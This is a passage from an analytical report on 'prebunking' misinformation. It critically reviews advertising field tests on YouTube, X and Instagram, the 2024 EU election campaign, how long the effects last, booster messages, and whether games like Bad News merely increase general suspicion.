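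The comparison between the groups is a bigger weakness. Viewers could skip the advertisement, so the treated group included only people who chose to watch at least 30 seconds of a cartoon about manipulation. The control group matched them on demographics but also included people who would have skipped it. Some of the 5 points may therefore reflect who watches such videos, not what the videos teach. Van der Linden and colleagues later called this a randomised field study, but the 2022 paper describes a matched control group, not random assignment. By its figures, only about 4% of the viewers who got a question answered it.

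### X: too few people saw the video

YouTube does not publish data on what its users watch, so the 2022 test could not show whether anyone behaved differently. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, four of the test's five researchers and five others used Twitter (now X), where they could read what people posted.

The researchers started from 4,963 accounts with at least one post that Birdwatch, the platform's volunteer fact-checking programme, had classified as misinformation. They collected recent followers of these accounts and removed likely bots and accounts with 100 or fewer followers, which left 967,640. These users were selected because they followed accounts that had shared misinformation. Many may never have shared any themselves, although the paper describes them as having done so.

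Some accounts were assigned to see a 30-second video on emotional manipulation, and others a video of similar length about how children learn. The advertising cost $15,562.72. In a pilot with 100,000 accounts per group, 0.47% of the posts with links in each group led to unreliable news sites. The main study found no reduction in angry, fearful or sad posts.

The main reason is probably that few of the listed people saw the video. To protect privacy, X targeted only a random 30% of an uploaded list and filled the rest of the audience with other users it automatically matched to the list. About a quarter of the targeted users saw a video, so only about 7.5% of the listed people did, and the researchers could not identify them.

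When some people assigned to a treatment never receive it, researchers can analyse the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control, including people who never saw anything. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect. An as-treated analysis counts only the people who received the treatment. This avoids the dilution, but people who watch a video to the end differ from people who don't, and that difference can look like an effect of the video.

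The X researchers had to compare whole lists because they did not know who had watched the video. If it made viewers post a tenth fewer links to unreliable sites, a large effect for a 30-second animation, and 7.5% of the group saw it, the group's share of such links would fall only from 0.470% to about 0.467%. Two groups can easily differ that much by chance, even with more than eight million posts in each pilot group. The researchers therefore describe their result as a failure to deliver the treatment, not as evidence that the video doesn't work.

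They also used the data to show how easily a noisy field study can produce a false success. Their method was to compare how much each group's retweets changed from before the advertisements to after, and they repeated it for several time windows:

- Over the whole period, the groups differed significantly on most emotions, although earlier research suggests that this video's effect fades within 48 hours.
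- In the windows of 24 and 12 hours on each side of the start, some positive and negative emotions rose and others fell, but not the ones the video warns about.
- In the window of one hour on each side, almost every difference disappeared.

Using a second statistical method, the researchers found no effect when they grouped the posts into six-hour blocks. With one-hour blocks, they found small increases in retweets expressing anger and sadness, the opposite of what they had predicted. Had they tried only one of these versions, they could have published a success, a failure or a backfire, depending on which they chose. This is a good reason to distrust any field study of sharing in which the researchers did not fix the time window in advance.

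A better-delivered video might still have done little, since most people who share misinformation seem to do so out of partisanship or habit, not by mistake. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated what would happen if the effect of the better YouTube video lasted a full month and better recognition led to proportionally less sharing. Even under these generous assumptions, the simulated effect was small.

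Other research on X found the same gap between noticing an advertisement and acting on it. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) showed advertisements to 28,582 users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The advertisements asked them to follow better sources and were not prebunks. One version got clearly more clicks than the others, but the advertisements didn't change whom people followed.

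### Instagram: 21 points among people who kept watching

In February 2025, van der Linden and colleagues put a 19-second video about emotional manipulation into the Instagram stories of 375,597 people in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. The video used a fake headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer as its weakened dose of manipulation. Between one and ten days later, the researchers asked a single question, whether another made-up headline was an example of "fearmongering" or a "false dilemma". Of those who had watched the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the control group.

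Instagram's advertising tools don't allow random assignment, so the researchers assigned people by birth month. People born in April, July or October formed the control group, and people born in other months could get the video. Birth month is a good substitute because it has no obvious connection to how well someone spots manipulation.

But the researchers then asked the question only of people who had watched at least half of the video, or about ten seconds. That was 45,285 people, 12% of those the advertisement reached. The control group still included people who would have scrolled past the video. As a result, the two groups were no longer comparable, as they had been when divided by birth month.

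The response rates suggest that the difference matters. In the treated group, 403 people answered the poll, or 0.85% of the times it appeared, compared with 0.34% in the control group. (The paper's text gives the control group's size as 188,137 and its data table as 118,137. Only the smaller number can be right, because the poll appeared 119,101 times.) Van der Linden and colleagues argue that any bias from people choosing to answer is the same in both groups, but the treated group answered two and a half times as often.

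They also report that treated people clicked about three times as often on a link to learn more, and suggest that the video can change online behaviour. That ratio is close to the ratio between the two groups' response rates, and one would expect it if the ten-second rule had simply selected people who tend to tap on things.

The poll is hard to interpret. People who guessed would have been right half the time, but the control group did worse than that, and the treated group did only about ten points better than guessing. Someone who remembered only that the advertisement was about fear could also have picked the right answer without having learned to recognise anything.

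If the video improved its watchers' performance by 21 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain across everyone the advertisement reached would be about 2.6 points. This rough intention-to-treat estimate is close to the results on the other platforms. A poll five months later found a gap of similar size, though probably among different people.

Van der Linden and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that testing people who hadn't watched the video would tell them little. That is reasonable for finding out whether the video can teach anything, but an election office deciding whether to buy advertisements needs to know how they affect everyone it pays to reach.

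### Europe: 120 million people and a lift of 1.5 points

The largest campaign so far ran from 15 May to 19 June 2024, around the European Parliament elections. Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, ran it with Google and Jigsaw. The campaign paid for advertisements aimed at people aged 45 and over in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland. According to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, it reached over 120 million people on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

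In three cartoons, a detective spots the signs of scapegoating, discrediting opponents and decontextualisation (presenting real material in a false context). Moonshot's definition of decontextualisation includes AI-generated content without context, the closest any of the four tests came to covering AI deception. The videos never mentioned elections.

YouTube asked a sample of viewers one question within 48 hours, and 304,565 people in four countries took part. Viewers recognised the technique 1.53 points more often than the control groups. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the scapegoating video had none in Poland. Each video had only one test question, so the choice of headline could explain some of the successes and failures.

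Several things could explain why the lift was so much smaller than in 2022. The viewers were older, the techniques were different, and Moonshot may have surveyed people who had skipped most of the video. Moonshot does not say how much of a video someone had to watch to count as a viewer.

Moonshot also estimates that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation. It multiplied each video's lift by the number of people the video reached, so a lift of 2.1 points among a million people counts as 21,000 improved viewers. The reach figures for each video in Moonshot's appendix add up to about 120 million across the five countries. If the headline reach figure is this sum, anyone who saw all three videos is counted three times, and the campaign may have reached far fewer than 120 million different people.

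### The controlled tests that followed

Three months after the elections, researchers from Moonshot, Jigsaw and several universities tested the same videos under controlled conditions. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 19,735 people aged 45 and over watched one of the videos or a clip of Lionel Messi football highlights. They then judged 16 to 18 headlines or statements, some manipulative and some not.

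| Improvement over the control group, in standard deviations (d) | 50-second videos | 20-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| Telling manipulative from ordinary items on a 7-point scale | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Picking the right technique, or "none of the above" | 0.20 to 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Preferring to share ordinary over manipulative items | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations in the first row is about a fifth of a point on the 7-point scale. The short videos taught people to name techniques nearly as well as the long ones, but only the short video on discrediting measurably changed how manipulative people found the items. Advertisers therefore face a trade-off, because YouTube lets them make a 20-second advertisement unskippable.

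The videos improved sharing decisions almost entirely by making people more willing to share ordinary items, rather than less willing to share manipulative ones. The long scapegoating video even made people slightly more willing to share scapegoating posts. All the videos also made people more likely to see a manipulation technique in items that had none, which is relevant to whether prebunking can backfire.

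Results differed widely between countries. The decontextualisation video helped people in Spain identify the technique (d = 0.28), but Flemish-speaking Belgians who watched it did worse than the control group (d = −0.16). Some national samples had fewer than 150 people per video, too few to detect effects this small, so a null result in one country is weak evidence that a video didn't work there. The videos on scapegoating and discrediting also worked better for more educated people. According to Moonshot, the discrediting video produced a lift of 2.8 points among people with high education and 0.15 points among those with low education.

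Even these small effects were measured in an unusually attentive sample. The researchers excluded nearly 30% of otherwise eligible participants for failing attention checks, and advertisers can't screen their audiences this way.

Moonshot divided the controlled results by six before comparing them with the live ones, because field effects in similar research tend to be five or six times smaller. The adjusted average lift was 1.61 points, very close to the live figure of 1.53, but the agreement holds only for the average. For the three combinations of video and country where the live survey found no effect, the adjusted lifts were 1.05, 1.62 and 2.31 points. For the discrediting video in Italy, the live survey found a lift where the controlled results had shown none.

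Moonshot relied on the adjusted results to estimate the campaign's effect in Belgium and Hungary, where it had no live surveys. It also treated any lift below 0.8 points as zero, so its table shows "no lift" for Flemish-speaking viewers of the decontextualisation video, even though they performed worse.

### What one more correct answer costs

Suppose a campaign targets a million people and 7.5% of them see the video, as on X. If the video raises the share of viewers who can name the technique by 5 percentage points, as on YouTube, then 3,750 more of the 75,000 viewers can name it. At the YouTube price of 5 cents a view, the campaign costs $3,750, or $1 for each additional correct answer.

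Across all one million people targeted, the lift is 0.375 points. An experiment comparing everyone targeted with a control group would need about 280,000 answers in each group to detect this reliably, but about 1,600 to detect a lift of 5 points. Field researchers are therefore tempted to count only the people who watched.

Each additional correct answer costs the price of a view divided by the lift. The exposure rate doesn't affect this cost as long as the advertiser pays only for views, but it does limit how many people the campaign can help.

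| Campaign | Cost of a view | Lift | Cost of one more correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, both videos | 5 cents | 5 points | $1.00 |
| YouTube, emotional-language video only | 5 cents | about 2.5 points | $2.00 |
| European elections, at YouTube's 2022 price | 5 cents | 1.53 points | $3.27 |
| Instagram, counting only people who watched half | 16 cents | 21.3 points | $0.76 |

The Instagram row is the least reliable because of how the researchers chose the treated group. They emphasise a price of $8.25 per thousand impressions, or less than a cent each, but an impression only means that the advertisement appeared on a screen. About one impression in 18 led to someone watching half of the video. Advertising on X cost about 11 cents per recorded view, though platforms count views differently.

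These prices are low, and a campaign can be worth buying even at $3.27. But that is the price of getting one person to name a technique in a quiz soon after watching, not of getting a voter to resist a falsehood.

An election office would probably not want to advertise lessons on false dichotomies. If Alder County ran its warning about fake text messages as an advertisement, it could expect people to skip it about as often as they skipped these videos. On YouTube in 2022, 18% of people shown the advertisement watched for 30 seconds, so the county would do well to put "we never announce a move by text" in the first few seconds. The lift could be very different, because the county would be teaching one fact that voters can use immediately, and none of the four tests measured the effect of teaching such a fact.

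### Google's part in the research

Google had a role in all four tests. Its Jigsaw unit helped make the videos for the YouTube test, and Jigsaw staff co-authored the YouTube, X and European papers. Jigsaw also funded and helped design the Instagram study, and two of that study's authors declare research funding from Jigsaw. Google owns YouTube, which sold the advertising space for the YouTube test and supplied the surveys that measured its results. Fortune (2023) reported that by early 2023 Google was extending its own prebunking campaigns from Eastern Europe to Germany and preparing one for India.

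Google's involvement is no reason to dismiss the findings. The researchers published an effect on YouTube that missed their own threshold and a null result on X, both with a Google employee as a co-author. But the campaign material makes stronger claims than the journal papers. Moonshot concludes that the videos were effective in every country it studied, whereas the journal paper on the same surveys finds better technique discernment in only six of the 12 countries when it analyses them separately.

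Google's involvement also makes the lack of behavioural data harder to excuse. Roozenbeek and colleagues could not check whether their viewers went on to watch less manipulative content, because YouTube doesn't release that information, even though one of them worked for Google, which owns YouTube. Google could withhold a prebunking advertisement from a random set of users and compare what both groups watch afterwards. This intention-to-treat test would avoid the matching problems that spoiled the experiment on X.

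The American midterm elections of November 2026 would have been a good occasion for such a test. In September, the company's vice president for trust and safety set out its plans in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). The plans include official information about polling places, watermarks and labels for AI-generated content, disclosure rules for political advertisements, and a ban on content that misleads people about how, when or where to vote. They do not include prebunking videos.

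## How long does the protection last?

Protection from a prebunk starts to fade within days. Text that answered one specific claim kept about half its effect after a week and over a third after a month. Results for short videos range from no remaining effect after two days to no fading after five months, and most of that variation probably comes from whom the researchers tested and how.

An election office needs to know how long protection lasts to decide when to send its message. Voting often goes on for weeks, so a message sent on the eve of election day comes too late for everyone who has already voted, while one sent two months ahead may have worn off by the time a fake appears. Of the studies that followed up with participants, only Carey's and Linegar's dealt with rumours about how elections are run, and none used a deepfake, a fabricated notice or personalised AI content.

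### Text, games and videos over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough work on how the effect of prebunking fades. The team ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans and tested people immediately after a prebunk, about ten days later or about 30 days later. Some of the researchers had already found, in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), that the effect of the game *Bad News*, measured against a group who played Tetris, lasted longer when the same people were tested repeatedly. So in most of the new experiments they tested each prebunked person only once, with separate groups for each delay.

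The text experiment, with 1,825 people, was about climate change. The prebunk told readers that climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and refuted a misleading petition that suggests they don't. Participants later read the misinformation itself and estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening (the correct figure is 97%). The average estimate rose from 85% to 92% among people who had just read the prebunk, and fell from 84% to 80% among those who hadn't seen one.

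The gap between the groups was 0.74 standard deviations immediately after the prebunk, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The gap at 29 days was still statistically significant, although Maertens and colleagues had expected it to be gone by then. In their Bayesian analysis, the odds in favour of a remaining effect were only about two to one.

This experiment is the closest of the five to what an election office would do, because the prebunk answered the same claim that people later saw. But readers had just learned that scientists agree, and the test asked them how much scientists agree, so it partly measured whether they remembered a fact. That isn't a problem for an office that wants voters to remember a fact.

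In the game experiment, which had 674 participants, players of *Bad News* rated how reliable they found misleading posts. The game's effect on these ratings was 0.78 standard deviations immediately after playing and 0.24 after nine days, just short of statistical significance. It was no longer detectable after 29 days. The researchers conclude that the effects of games fade faster than those of text or video.

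It is too early to be sure whether text or a game protects people for longer. The game experiment had about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, and the margin of error around its nine-day result runs from zero to 0.50. That overlaps considerably with the margin for text after eight days, which runs from 0.21 to 0.56. The experiments also differed in subject, outcome and breadth, since the text covered one claim and the game taught six techniques. Maertens and colleagues cite earlier work in which text faded faster than a game when both taught techniques. That game was *Go Viral!*, about COVID-19 misinformation, and The Communication Initiative reports that its players were still better at spotting manipulation, and more confident about it, at least a week later.

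The other three experiments used the YouTube video on emotionally manipulative language. Viewers judged ten posts, each shown in either a manipulative or a neutral version of the same news story, so the researchers could measure discernment and not just suspicion. In the first of these experiments, with 2,219 people, a 30-second cut worked as well as the full video of one minute 48 seconds. This is useful for advertisers, since hardly anyone watches an advertisement for nearly two minutes. Results for short videos were somewhat less favourable in the European tests.

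The paper seems to contradict itself on how long the video works. The abstract lists video among the prebunks that can remain effective for a month, while the discussion reports that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks unless people got a booster. The month-long result comes from the last experiment, in which the effect was 0.30 standard deviations straight after the video and 0.23 after 29 days, or 78% of the original. The effect probably lasted longer in that experiment because everyone had judged the ten posts straight after watching.

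### Do people forget, or stop caring?

Maertens and colleagues compared three explanations for why the protection fades. In the motivation model, which follows McGuire, the prebunk makes people feel at risk of being misled, so they want to defend themselves, and the protection fades as that motivation does. In the memory model, people resist a falsehood for as long as they remember what the prebunk taught them. In the combined model, motivation helps people learn the lesson, and how well they remember it determines how long the protection lasts.

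The researchers measured motivation with survey questions and memory with a 12-question quiz on the prebunk's content. In all five experiments, memory predicted people's resistance better than motivation did. Motivation mattered somewhat in the text and video experiments, but in the game experiment it predicted only how much people remembered. Maertens and colleagues therefore favour the model that combines memory and motivation.

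The evidence is good enough to predict whose protection will last from how well they remember the prebunk, but it is weaker on whether memory is the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the prebunks but could not assign how well people remembered them. Attentive people probably remember a video better and also judge posts more carefully, which would produce the same pattern even if memory had no effect.

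Maertens and colleagues also argue that the effect follows something like the exponential forgetting curve, which the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. Protection fades fastest at first and then more slowly. McGuire had expected protection to grow before it faded. The new results are evidence against that, but they aren't decisive. Only one of the five experiments tested anyone between the first day and the eighth, so a rise over the first two or three days could have gone undetected.

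### What boosters did

Some participants got a booster eight or nine days after the first prebunk. In the text experiment, they read the same text again. After 29 days, they were 0.48 standard deviations ahead of people with no prebunk, compared with 0.28 for those who had read the text once, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the game experiment, the booster was a five-minute version of *Bad News*, and after 29 days the researchers could not detect an effect with or without the booster.

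The last video experiment tested three boosters. One was a repeat of the original video. A "threat" booster used emotional music and warned people about manipulation without explaining how it works. A "memory" booster explained again how manipulation works, without the music or the warnings.

| Second video, on about day 9 | Gain in discernment on day 29, in scale points | Extra questions right on the memory quiz, compared with no booster |
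|---|---|---|
| None (unrelated video) | 0.34 | – |
| Threat booster | 0.38 | 0.20, not significant |
| Original video again | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Memory booster | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The gain right after the first video was 0.44 points, so people who got the memory booster did better a month later than viewers had on the first day. The other two boosters added almost nothing.

Maertens and colleagues present boosters in general as effective and say that they work by strengthening memory, but their results support a narrower claim. Seeing the original video again improved quiz scores the most but barely changed how well people judged posts, and the booster game improved players' memory without a detectable effect on their ratings. If remembering were enough, both should have improved people's judgments. One possible explanation is that the quiz tests memory of details, such as which headline the video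 used as an example, and people can remember an example without being able to apply the lesson. Another is that people pay less attention to a video they have already seen. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The threat booster's result is little evidence for or against the motivation model, because the booster failed to raise people's motivation. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper for the journal, doubted that the booster could work. He argued in the published *Peer Review File* that people who feel threatened still need some content to think about. The result fits Carey's finding that a prebunk worked as well without its forewarning. On this evidence, an office that can send a second message should use it to explain the facts again in a new way, without trying to alarm people.

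Reminders also seem to help with debunking. *Time Is the Fire in Which Message Effects Burn* reports two experiments with 6,983 people. The effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks, but simple "accuracy reminders" made them last significantly longer.

Another reviewer objected to the words "long-term" and "inoculation" for effects this short, writing that "No vaccination would be considered to be effective in the 'long run'" if it lasted 30 days. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term. That is true, but an election official won't understand the phrase that way. The team kept the title and added a warning that psychological inoculation protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

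### Two days or five months?

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, examined whether a test right after a prebunk prolongs its effect. In their first experiment, with 503 people, some participants watched a video and then immediately judged social media posts, while others only watched. Two days later, those who had judged posts were 0.42 standard deviations better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, while those who had only watched were 0.01 better. A second experiment, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, gave very similar results. The researchers also found that the test strengthened people's memory of the lesson.

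The estimate of zero is imprecise because 503 people were split between at least three groups. Its margin of error must be about 0.2 in either direction, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect. If the YouTube test is right, some effect does last for most of a day, because its viewers typically answered 18 hours after watching and had not practised. But the gap between practising and only watching was large, and it explains why Maertens and colleagues found that the same kind of video worked for a month when they tested everyone at the start.

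This is a problem for advertising campaigns, because almost nobody who sees an advertisement takes a quiz afterwards. But Capewell and colleagues found that showing unrelated videos alongside the prebunk did not weaken it, so the other content in a social media feed may not weaken it either.

The election experiments share this weakness to some degree. Carey and Linegar both questioned participants straight after the prebunk and again later, and the early questions probably helped them remember the facts. The climate text is more reassuring, since the people tested after eight days had answered no questions in between and still showed half of the original effect. People seem to need less practice to retain facts about one claim than to retain a skill, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

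The five-month result comes from the Instagram study by van der Linden and colleagues. The gap between people who had watched half of the video and a control group was 21.4 percentage points in February 2025 and 22.2 points in July. Van der Linden's team suggests the effect lasted because a lesson on a single technique is easy to remember, but acknowledges that the people who answered the second poll may have been more motivated.

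A simpler explanation is that people who watch a 19-second video differ from people who scroll past it. Memory of the video should fade, as it did in every controlled experiment, but there is no reason for that difference to fade. If this selection caused most of the gap in February, we would expect the same gap in July, and the poll found it. The treated group also still clicked the link to learn more at nearly three times the control group's rate, as it had in February. The lack of fading is therefore a reason to doubt that the video caused the gap.

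Dropout is a milder problem in the other studies. In the text experiment, 48% of the people due for the 30-day test did not complete it, and in the last video experiment, 60% left before the end. The groups lost similar shares, so the comparison between them is probably fair, but it describes only people who keep coming back to surveys. Those who finished the last video experiment were 53 years old on average, compared with 46 in the two earlier ones. The 78% also comes from comparing the 2,220 people who stayed with all 5,703 who took the first test. If the people who stayed had learned more from the video to begin with, they kept less than 78% of what they learned.

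The table compares the follow-ups. It leaves out the YouTube and European advertising tests and the replication by Fransen and colleagues because each measured its effect at only one stage. Each share is the later effect divided by the first one, and most have wide margins of error.

| Study | Format and subject | Outcome | Interval | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maertens and colleagues | Text, climate change | Estimate of scientists' agreement | 8 days | 52% |
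| Maertens and colleagues | Same text | Same | 29 days | 38%, or 64% with a booster |
| Maertens and colleagues | Game, six techniques | Reliability ratings of misleading posts | 9 days | 31%, not significant |
| Maertens and colleagues | Same game | Same | 29 days | Not detectable, even with a booster |
| Maertens and colleagues | Video, emotional language, no test at the start | Telling manipulative from neutral posts | Within two weeks | Not detectable |
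| Maertens and colleagues | Same video, with a test at the start | Same | 29 days | 78%, or about 150% with the memory booster |
| Capewell and colleagues | Video, no test at the start | Telling untrustworthy from neutral posts | 2 days | About none |
| Capewell and colleagues | Same video, with a test at the start | Same | 2 days | Still detectable |
| The Communication Initiative | Game, COVID-19 | Spotting manipulation; confidence | 1 week | Still detectable |
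| van der Linden and colleagues | Instagram video, emotional manipulation | One question with two possible answers | 5 months | 104%, probably because of who watched |
| Linegar and colleagues, August 2024 | Articles, election rumours | Belief in the rumour | 1 to 3 weeks | Smaller, still detectable |
| Linegar and colleagues, autumn 2024 | Mostly chatbots, election rumours | Belief in the rumour | 1 to 3 weeks | 63% |
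| Linegar and colleagues, autumn 2024 | Same | Confidence in the national count | 1 to 3 weeks | 50%, not significant |
| Carey and colleagues, United States | Articles, election security | Estimates of fraud | 1 to 3 months | Detectable on some questions |

The outcomes in the table are too different to rank the formats by the last column. A person can estimate how many scientists agree by remembering one fact, but scoring well on the video test requires applying a general lesson to ten unfamiliar posts.

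### What fading means for timing

The simplest model of fading uses a half-life, the time in which an effect shrinks by half:

E(t) = E0 × 2^(−t/h)

E0 is the gain immediately after the prebunk, t is the number of days since then, and h is the half-life in days. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alder County's message makes voters 10 percentage points better at rejecting a fake text, with a half-life of 7 days. The gain is 5 points after one week, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three. If the county sends a booster on day 14 that restores the full 10 points, the gain on day 21 is 5 points.

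Maertens and colleagues describe the shape of the curve but give no half-life. One can be estimated from their effect sizes, although no single number fits well. The text's effect initially halved in eight or nine days, then faded with a half-life of about 47 days over the next three weeks. Forgetting curves typically slow like this, but chance could also have produced the pattern, because a constant half-life of about 15 days is within the margins of error of both follow-ups. At that rate, Alder County would have 3.8 points left on day 21 without the booster and 7.2 with it. The game's results imply a half-life of about 5 days and the last video experiment's about 80, but the game's nine-day effect could have been zero and the video's viewers had all practised.

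In this model, a booster on day 14 gives exactly the same result on day 21 as a first message sent on day 14, so the earlier message protects people only until day 14. An office that can pay for one message should therefore send it shortly before most people are likely to encounter the falsehood. An earlier message is worth paying for if voting has already begun or rumours are already spreading. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), an evidence brief on the Global South, concludes that neither brief nor intensive training reliably has lasting effects, and similarly recommends brief, cheap training immediately before events such as elections.

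The model may underestimate the benefit of boosters, because protection might also fade more slowly after a second lesson than after the first. In the text experiment, the effect three weeks after the second reading was 0.48 standard deviations, while the results for a single reading suggest about 0.3 after the same interval. This hints at slower fading, but the margin of error includes 0.3. In their reply to the reviewers, Maertens and colleagues call it "very likely" that more than five boosters would protect people for many months, but none of their experiments gave anyone more than one.

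### Months of repetition

A longer or more engaging single lesson does not seem to be enough for lasting protection. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites an hour-long, in-person training session held in the Indian state of Bihar during the 2019 general election. The session did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation when they were tested about two weeks later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a similar limit for conversations with an AI model, at least when they correct false beliefs people already hold.

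Researchers in South Africa tried repetition instead. From October 2020 they recruited social media users through Facebook, and the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent most of them three fact-checks every two weeks for six months over WhatsApp. Some people got a one-sentence summary of each with a link, and others got a podcast of four to eight minutes. The fact-checks debunked claims already in circulation about politics, health and other viral topics, but the researchers wanted to know whether six months of them would also work as a prebunk against stories that Africa Check had not covered.

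The fact-checks helped a little. At the end of the six months, people who had received them were 0.06 standard deviations better at telling true stories from false ones, and 0.11 standard deviations more sceptical of well-known conspiracy theories. They doubted the false stories more, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The short text messages and a podcast with a sympathetic tone towards worried listeners worked best. But recipients did not change where they got their news or check stories more often.

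These gains are much smaller than the 0.30 that a 30-second video produced on the first day, and they took about 39 fact-checks. But the comparison favors the video. The South African figures include everyone assigned to receive the messages, whether or not they read them, and the test stories were unrelated to the lessons. The video's viewers had to watch it, and then looked for the technique they had just learned about.

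The gains also appeared only among people whom the researchers paid for correct answers in monthly quizzes about the fact-checks. Others got the same messages with quizzes about popular culture, and they improved little. Payment gave people a reason to read, and the quizzes made them recall what they had read, so the gains could come from Capewell's practice effect or simply from closer attention. The distinction hardly matters to an election office, because voters will have neither the payment nor the quizzes. Only about half of the people who enrolled completed the final survey, which came at the end of the six months, and there was no later survey. The experiment therefore shows what steady repetition can build up, but not how long it lasts once the messages stop.

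The best evidence of lasting protection comes from schools. *Countering Misinformation* reports a field experiment with over 13,500 adolescents aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar. A state agency helped run a four-month course, mostly about health misinformation, and the students became better at telling true information from false. They were still better at it four months after the course ended, even with political misinformation, which the course had not been about. Their parents had also improved. A course like this costs far more than an advertisement, and an election office could not organize one in the weeks before a vote.

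## Can prebunking backfire?

Prebunking can make people doubt true information as well as false, and the game *Bad News* seems to have done this in several experiments. Researchers have also worried that a prebunk might spread a falsehood by repeating it, or annoy people into rejecting the message, but the evidence for both is weak. Almost everything known about how prebunking affects belief in true information comes from studies of ordinary headlines, tweets and statements about news, health and climate. None of the experiments used a fabricated notice or personalised AI content. Warnings about deepfakes may lower trust in real video, and their effects should be studied separately.

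### Telling skill from suspicion

Suppose researchers show people a mixture of true and false items and ask them to call each one true or false. H is the share of false items that people call false, and F is the share of true items that people call false. A successful prebunk raises H, but if F rises just as much, people have only become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, turns these two shares into separate measures of discernment (d') and response bias (c):

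d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d' means that people are better at telling the items apart. When c is 0, people have no leaning either way. A positive c means that they lean towards calling things true, and a negative c that they lean towards calling things false. (Some researchers count a true item called true as the "hit", which leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

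| Invented example | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prebunk | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After: more suspicious, no better at telling items apart | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After: better at telling items apart | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

A study that showed people only fakes would find the outcomes in the last two rows equally successful. In the last row, c moves towards "false" because people catch more of the fakes, although they doubt no more true items than before. Critics of prebunking could mistake this for a backfire, but a shift in response bias is not harmful in itself, so F is the better measure of harm.

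The harm depends heavily on what share of messages are fake. Suppose a voter receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them fake, and prebunking raises the share they reject from 60% to 70% of the fakes and from 30% to 40% of the genuine messages. The voter then rejects 35 fakes instead of 30, but also 380 genuine messages instead of 285, which is 19 more genuine messages rejected for every extra fake. Real life is closer to this example than to laboratory tests, where half or more of the items are often false.

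People also start out fairly sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, but they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32). Some of this caution probably comes from the setting, since people who volunteer to judge headlines expect some to be fake. Even so, the result suggests that most people don't need to become more suspicious in general.

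### The case against *Bad News*

The first serious challenge came from outside the group that developed the games. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five published papers on *Bad News* and the COVID-19 game *Go Viral!*. Of the 41 papers they considered, only these five had ratings of both true and false items and obtainable raw data. Some of the original teams had collected ratings of true items but ignored them. In the trial in *Good News about Bad News*, for example, participants rated three true tweets and 18 false ones, but the researchers left the true ones out of their report.

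Participants in these studies had rated items on a 7-point scale, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that doesn't depend on where someone draws the line between "true" and "false". An AUC of 0.5 means people are guessing, and an AUC of 1 means they always rate true items above false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured response bias separately.

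In seven of the eight groups of players in the data, answers shifted significantly towards "false" after the game, by between 0.27 and 1.40 standard deviations. Five of the eight groups did not improve significantly at telling true from false. Among the 96 players in the trial from *Good News about Bad News*, the AUC, a measure of this ability, rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while response bias moved by 0.47 standard deviations.

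Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games do not improve discernment when the true and false items are comparable. That condition matters because discernment did improve in three groups. In the largest, with 13,564 players, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The developers invented the false items in that study, while the two true ones were global news stories that players had already rated close to the top of the scale. General suspicion would barely affect ratings of a story that everyone knows is true, so this is a fair reason to discount the result. In one *Go Viral!* experiment, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players but also from 0.84 to 0.86 in a control group, so the choice of items probably explains most of the gain. These arguments are reasonable, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had not preregistered the analysis, and a reader more sympathetic to the games could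 have weighed the exceptions differently.

Some of the shift towards "false" seems to come from rating the same items twice. In one experiment, the control group also became more suspicious, by 0.55 standard deviations compared with 1.40 for the players, so only the difference between the groups can be due to the game.

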